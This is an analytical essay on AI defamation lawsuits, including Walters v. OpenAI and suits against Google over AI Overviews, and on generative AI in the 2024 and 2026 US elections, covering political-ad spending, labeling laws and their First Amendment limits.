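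Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. To prove negligence, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and that OpenAI had not done it. He offered no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters did not try to rebut him. His lawyer argued that it was careless to release a product that OpenAI knew would make up statements about people. Cason replied that such a rule would amount to strict liability and would prevent anyone from operating a language model, however careful they were.

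Wang and Musser agree with her that knowing about the general risk can't be enough. In its brief, the clinic suggested asking whether the company could have chosen a design that produced fewer errors without spoiling the product, or had failed to monitor its output properly. This is close to Volokh's approach. But Walters proposed no better design, so his case is poor evidence of how the approach would do in court. Goldman argued that relying on industry practice is also a problem because OpenAI largely sets it.

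Cason added that Walters would have lost even if OpenAI had been negligent, because he was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights, and had to prove actual malice. Cason relied on Walters's fame as a commentator, the size of his audience and his ability to respond on the air. Walters objected that there had been no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one. This seems a fair point, since otherwise a company whose chatbot invented a scandal in a person's field could demand a higher standard of proof from him.

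Walters argued in his brief that OpenAI's disclaimers were evidence of actual malice, because a company that constantly warns that its product makes things up knows that it is circulating falsehoods. But actual malice concerns a particular statement, and Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the answer Riehl received was probably false. A complaint from Walters might have given OpenAI that knowledge for any later repetition, but he never asked for a correction.

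The third reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation for actual harm. That admission rebutted any presumption of harm. He could not get punitive damages either, in part because Georgia requires a plaintiff to request a correction or retraction first.

AEI's article praises the result because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what chatbots tell them. This is persuasive for journalists, but someone choosing a bakery is not going to spend 90 minutes on research, and a warning costs the company almost nothing. A Georgia trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts. Goldman thought the suit so weak that it offered only limited insight into when AI companies might be liable.

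### Hood and the suits against Google

Hood's complaint was stronger than Walters's in at least one respect, because he told OpenAI about the error. Australian law also has no equivalent of the actual malice rule. But Hood's complaint was not among the three formal filings that Volokh knew of in July 2025. Those were *Walters*, Battle's suit, and a complaint to Norway's data protection authority from a man whom ChatGPT had accused of killing his sons. Walters would not have had an easy case in England either, because a claimant there must show serious harm to his reputation. Tedone thinks this would be difficult when the only reader did not believe the statement.

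Google has since become the main defendant. Its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued in 2025, alleging that customers had canceled contracts because an Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A business that can point to lost sales avoids the problem that Walters created with his deposition. According to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026), a Munich court found in 2026 that AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the ruling.

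Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him. He had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, but later dropped that case. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the Google case (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

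Starbuck argues that Google acted with malice by deliberately building a bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) describes this as a chatbot allegedly ratting out its maker. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence, because it was too early to rule out that the software could examine its own programming. The theory's obvious weakness is that it requires a court to believe Bard's description of its own design was accurate even though its description of Starbuck was false. Unless Google's records support him, what Bard said about its design may also be a hallucination.

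*Keene v. Google*, in federal court in Illinois, is a better test of what happens after a company receives a complaint. James Keene went into a prison for the FBI to befriend a suspected serial killer, which Apple TV dramatized in *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google stated that he was serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. The software apparently confused him with the suspected killer, much as Microsoft's confused the two Battles. Google's answer cited Wikipedia, but according to the lawsuit the Wikipedia article contained no such statement.

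In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed a new complaint on October 14, alleging that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong. One of them, from June 2026, was that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Google had not responded to the new complaint by the next day. Keene is an author and television producer, so the court may well treat him as a public figure. If it does, he will probably need to find out who at Google read his complaints and what they did about them.

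## Present harms, elections and the rules for AI-generated political content

Jurecic's other two interviews from 2023 were about harms that rarely fit into a defamation suit, in which one person seeks money for one false statement. In October she and Perault asked Janet Haven of Data & Society how to weigh AI's everyday harms against the risk of extinction, and what regulation Haven wanted. In November she and Lostri asked Perault and Brennen which fears about AI in elections were overstated.

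### Janet Haven and everyday harms

Jurecic and colleagues identify the paper Haven brought up in the interview as Michele Gilman's *Democratizing AI* (2023). Gilman is a law professor at the University of Baltimore. Haven's institute published the paper, so it is a good guide to the kind of regulation Haven favors, though not to how she ranks everyday harms against extinction, which Gilman doesn't discuss.

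Gilman uses "AI" to mean automated decision-making systems in general, and her examples have little to do with chatbots. Joe Clark lost his food service job during the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance on a state website. He got online with a smartphone, and the site did not fully work on one. Nancy Morrell, whom Medicaid pays to care for her disabled sister, had to verify her hours and location with an app. She could not access the app for several weeks, and her paychecks came late. Federal law required states to seek "stakeholder input" when they adopted such apps but did not define the term.

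Gilman proposes giving people a say in AI systems that will affect them before anyone decides to use those systems. Her model is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects and hear from the public before approving it. She wants a similar, enforceable statute for AI, with money for outreach and technical advisers. In her view, companies' advisory councils don't count because they give no power to the communities AI affects. She thinks such a law might have helped tenants in Brooklyn whose landlord planned in 2019 to replace their keys with facial recognition. They had to protest and file a legal complaint before he dropped the plan.

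This is convincing for an apartment building, where it is clear whom to ask. It is harder to see how it would work for ChatGPT, which has users all over the world and no fixed purpose. Gilman includes large language models among the technologies that need public participation, but she gives no example of how to do it. Studies of environmental reviews found that participation improves results on average, though she acknowledges that it can backfire when badly run.

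Other people worry most about extreme risks. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue, roughly, that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, that nobody knows how to make sure such systems will pursue the goals their makers intended, and that correcting one that doesn't may be impossible. Nobody can learn from extinction afterward, so they think even a fairly small chance of it justifies a lot of work now. Consulting benefit claimants would do little to reduce that risk. But a law that let outsiders stop a dangerous system before its release could help with both present harms and extreme risks, so the two camps compete for legislators' attention more than they contradict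 each other.

Jurecic and Perault put the extinction argument to Haven as a serious question. Lawfare's jab at uninformed talk of extinction was unsigned, and it doesn't show that Jurecic rejected the argument.

### The report on political ads

By late 2023 commentators were warning that generative AI would fill the 2024 campaign with cheap, realistic and personally tailored deception. Brennen and Perault's *The new political ad machine*, the report that Jurecic and Lostri asked about, compared these warnings with the academic evidence. Perault and Brennen (2023) summarized the results in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*. They found little evidence that political ads or single pieces of online misinformation do much to change people's minds, or that AI would alter this, though they said the research was limited.

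Perault and Brennen were more concerned about small races. In a town council race with hardly any other advertising and no press coverage, a fake video of a candidate few voters know anything about could do more damage than a fake video of a presidential candidate whom voters have watched for years. They also thought the research supported concerns about AI-generated ads amplifying bias.

Legislators were mostly proposing rules about the technology, such as mandatory labels on AI-made ads, watermarks or bans on deceptive AI content. Perault and Brennen saw little evidence that labels or watermarks would work, and they wanted laws aimed at the harm itself. If someone texts Lopez's supporters that Tuesday's election is on Wednesday, she may lose votes, but a labeling law would not apply if he wrote the message without AI. A broad labeling law would apply to Lopez if she used AI to put a prettier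 sky behind her bakery, even though this deceives nobody about anything important.

They therefore recommended outlawing voter suppression, which they said no federal statute prohibited (federal law does ban intimidating voters), and giving the Justice Department more money to enforce civil rights law. They said local governments should "flood the zone" with accurate information, perhaps with AI's help. To learn more, they also proposed research funding and public archives of ads. Pluribus News highlighted their proposal to make campaigns submit copies of their ads with their financial reports.

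Perault and Brennen argued that it makes little difference whether somebody makes a deceptive image with AI or Photoshop. That seems right for the voter who sees the image, but less so for the person deciding whether to make it. Nobody would have paid a special effects team to fake a video of a town council candidate, but AI makes that expense unnecessary. AI may therefore matter most in the races that worried them. Their approach also leaves a gap. A voter suppression law wouldn't cover a fake video in which Lopez promises to close the library, because the video contains no false information about how to vote.

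### What happened in 2024

The most famous AI incident of the 2024 campaign was the kind of lie they wanted to outlaw. Shortly before New Hampshire's January primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible, Steven Kramer, $6 million for faking the caller ID, an offense that doesn't require AI. But a state jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, so a law aimed at the harm doesn't guarantee a conviction.

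Little else that year matched the warnings. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor analyzed 78 pieces of political content made with AI and found that much of it was not deceptive, according to Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections*. In August, according to the Atlantic Council (2024), Microsoft's analysts reported that many foreign propagandists had gone back to simpler tricks, such as putting a trusted logo on false information. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared forecasts of "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the elections of 2023 and 2024 and concluded, as its title suggests, that panic was premature.

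Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, agreed that the predicted catastrophe had not happened but thought the data too limited for firm conclusions. They wrote that even a collection of nearly 500 examples going back to 2017 was nowhere near representative. Brennen was partly assessing his own forecast, so his caution is to his credit. The evidence is good enough to rule out an obvious disaster, but we can learn very little from it about town councils, because the people compiling examples mostly find the ones that make the news.

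### Jurecic and Thomas Rid on Doppelganger

Jurecic's fullest recorded remarks on exaggerated fears about elections come from an interview she conducted alone, three weeks before the 2024 vote. The interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), covers a Russian campaign that copied the websites of newspapers such as The Washington Post and planted one fake story in each copy. Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, had studied about 3,000 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind the campaign.

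Rid found that the agency was proud of being caught. One of its spreadsheets listed 163 press reports about its work, and a promotional video for the Kremlin mentioned the agency's exposure in the first sentence. Western alarm was the best proof of success it could show its funders. Rid thought journalists should still expose such operations, but soberly, and leave the minor ones to specialists.

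Jurecic largely agreed with him. She said the Russian troll farm of 2016 probably wasn't effective, as far as anyone could measure, but the theft and leaking of Democratic emails arguably was. She compared the contractor to American nonprofits and journalists who also benefit when disinformation looks important, and said she recognized the effort to impress funders with metrics. But she twice refused to conclude that the threat was imaginary, saying "there clearly is something there". She also suggested that stories about clumsy operations that hardly anyone clicked on could be useful because they show readers that disinformation "doesn't have to be scary".

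Jurecic observed that the Justice Department had "really played up" the campaign's use of AI, and asked whether this was an example of generative AI "destroying the truth" or of "the shoddiness of the work product". Rid had found a single example in the leak, a memo from June 2023 telling staff to use a chatbot to redo memes in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. Jurecic then asked whether AI had written the fake articles. Rid said that was hard to prove either way. He assumed there had been some use of AI, but said the irregular timing of the agency's social media comments suggested that people were doing the work.

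This question is the closest she comes to applying her skepticism about disinformation to AI, and her doubt was about one operation in 2024. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that in October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write nearly 100 stories for small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. Rid had pointed out that Doppelganger, by contrast, no longer even tried to fool journalists. The Iranian case supports his prediction that AI companies would be able to see operations that nobody else could.

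### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May, with about $20 million spent showing them, and 164 by early September, with nearly $80 million spent. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the project had found 220 by mid-October. After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's total and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

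That ratio implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024, which is hard to believe. The figure is probably so low because few people were looking for them. The Wesleyan researchers find ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own coders' suspicions, and they say they miss many. The totals also measure what sponsors paid to run the ads, so an expensive television ad with one AI-generated background counts in full. The increase is surely real, but its size is uncertain, and none of these figures shows that an ad changed anyone's vote. The midterms therefore did little to test Perault and Brennen's doubts about persuasion.

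Their report was about ads, but chatbots can also influence voters in conversation. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* cited a 2025 paper in which chatbots with a deliberate partisan bias significantly shifted voters' opinions, even among voters who started on the other side. So far the audience is small. Bode and Groome (2026) noted in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that a Pew survey found 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and that most political questions in two sets of chatbot conversations were requests for facts rather than advice on whom to support.

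Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. He found that about 92 to 95% of answers were accurate, with worse results in Spanish. An error rate of one in 12 to one in 20 is still high when a mistake could mean someone loses her vote. Labeling rules and bans on lying to voters don't help much here, since a label doesn't correct a wrong date and the bans don't cover hallucinations. More accurate official information might help, but election officials often lack the access, skills and time to use AI to produce it, according to research that Bode and Groome describe.

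Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed wrote that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily worried that politicians would dismiss real recordings as deepfakes, which he considers a worse danger than voters falling for fakes. A voter who asks a chatbot whether such a recording is real may get a confident wrong answer.

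### Labels, bans and the First Amendment

Google announced in September 2023 that it would require disclosure of AI in political ads, and Meta followed, according to GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads*. Researchers have had trouble using these disclosures. Meta lets them download a spreadsheet of political ads, but Brennen and colleagues found that it has no column showing which ads used AI.

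The law firm Wiley wrote in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that by June 2026 more than 30 states also had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, most commonly requiring a disclaimer, while federal law still did not regulate such ads. Yet in a report covered by Rogelberg in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), more than 70% of the AI campaign videos had no disclosure. Many of them may have been legal, since the rules differ from state to state. Campaigns also have a reason to avoid labels. Brennen told Marketplace in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that in his team's 2024 tests, labels hurt the candidates who used AI.

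Labeling an AI-generated political ad may not undo its effect on voters. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. PolitiFact found that the posts were real, but Talarico never read them on camera. The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that voters may keep the bad feeling such an ad gives them even when they know the ad is synthetic.

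The First Amendment limits the government's power to ban or otherwise restrict false political ads. American law doesn't require political ads to be true, as 2023 testimony from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

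In January 2025, a judge rejected an early challenge to Minnesota's deepfake ban without deciding whether the law violated the First Amendment. She ruled that one challenger faced no real threat of prosecution and that the other had waited too long to sue.

The kind of law Perault and Brennen prefer has stronger constitutional support. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A state could therefore punish the man who texts Lopez's supporters the wrong election day, but it would have a much harder time punishing whoever made the library video.
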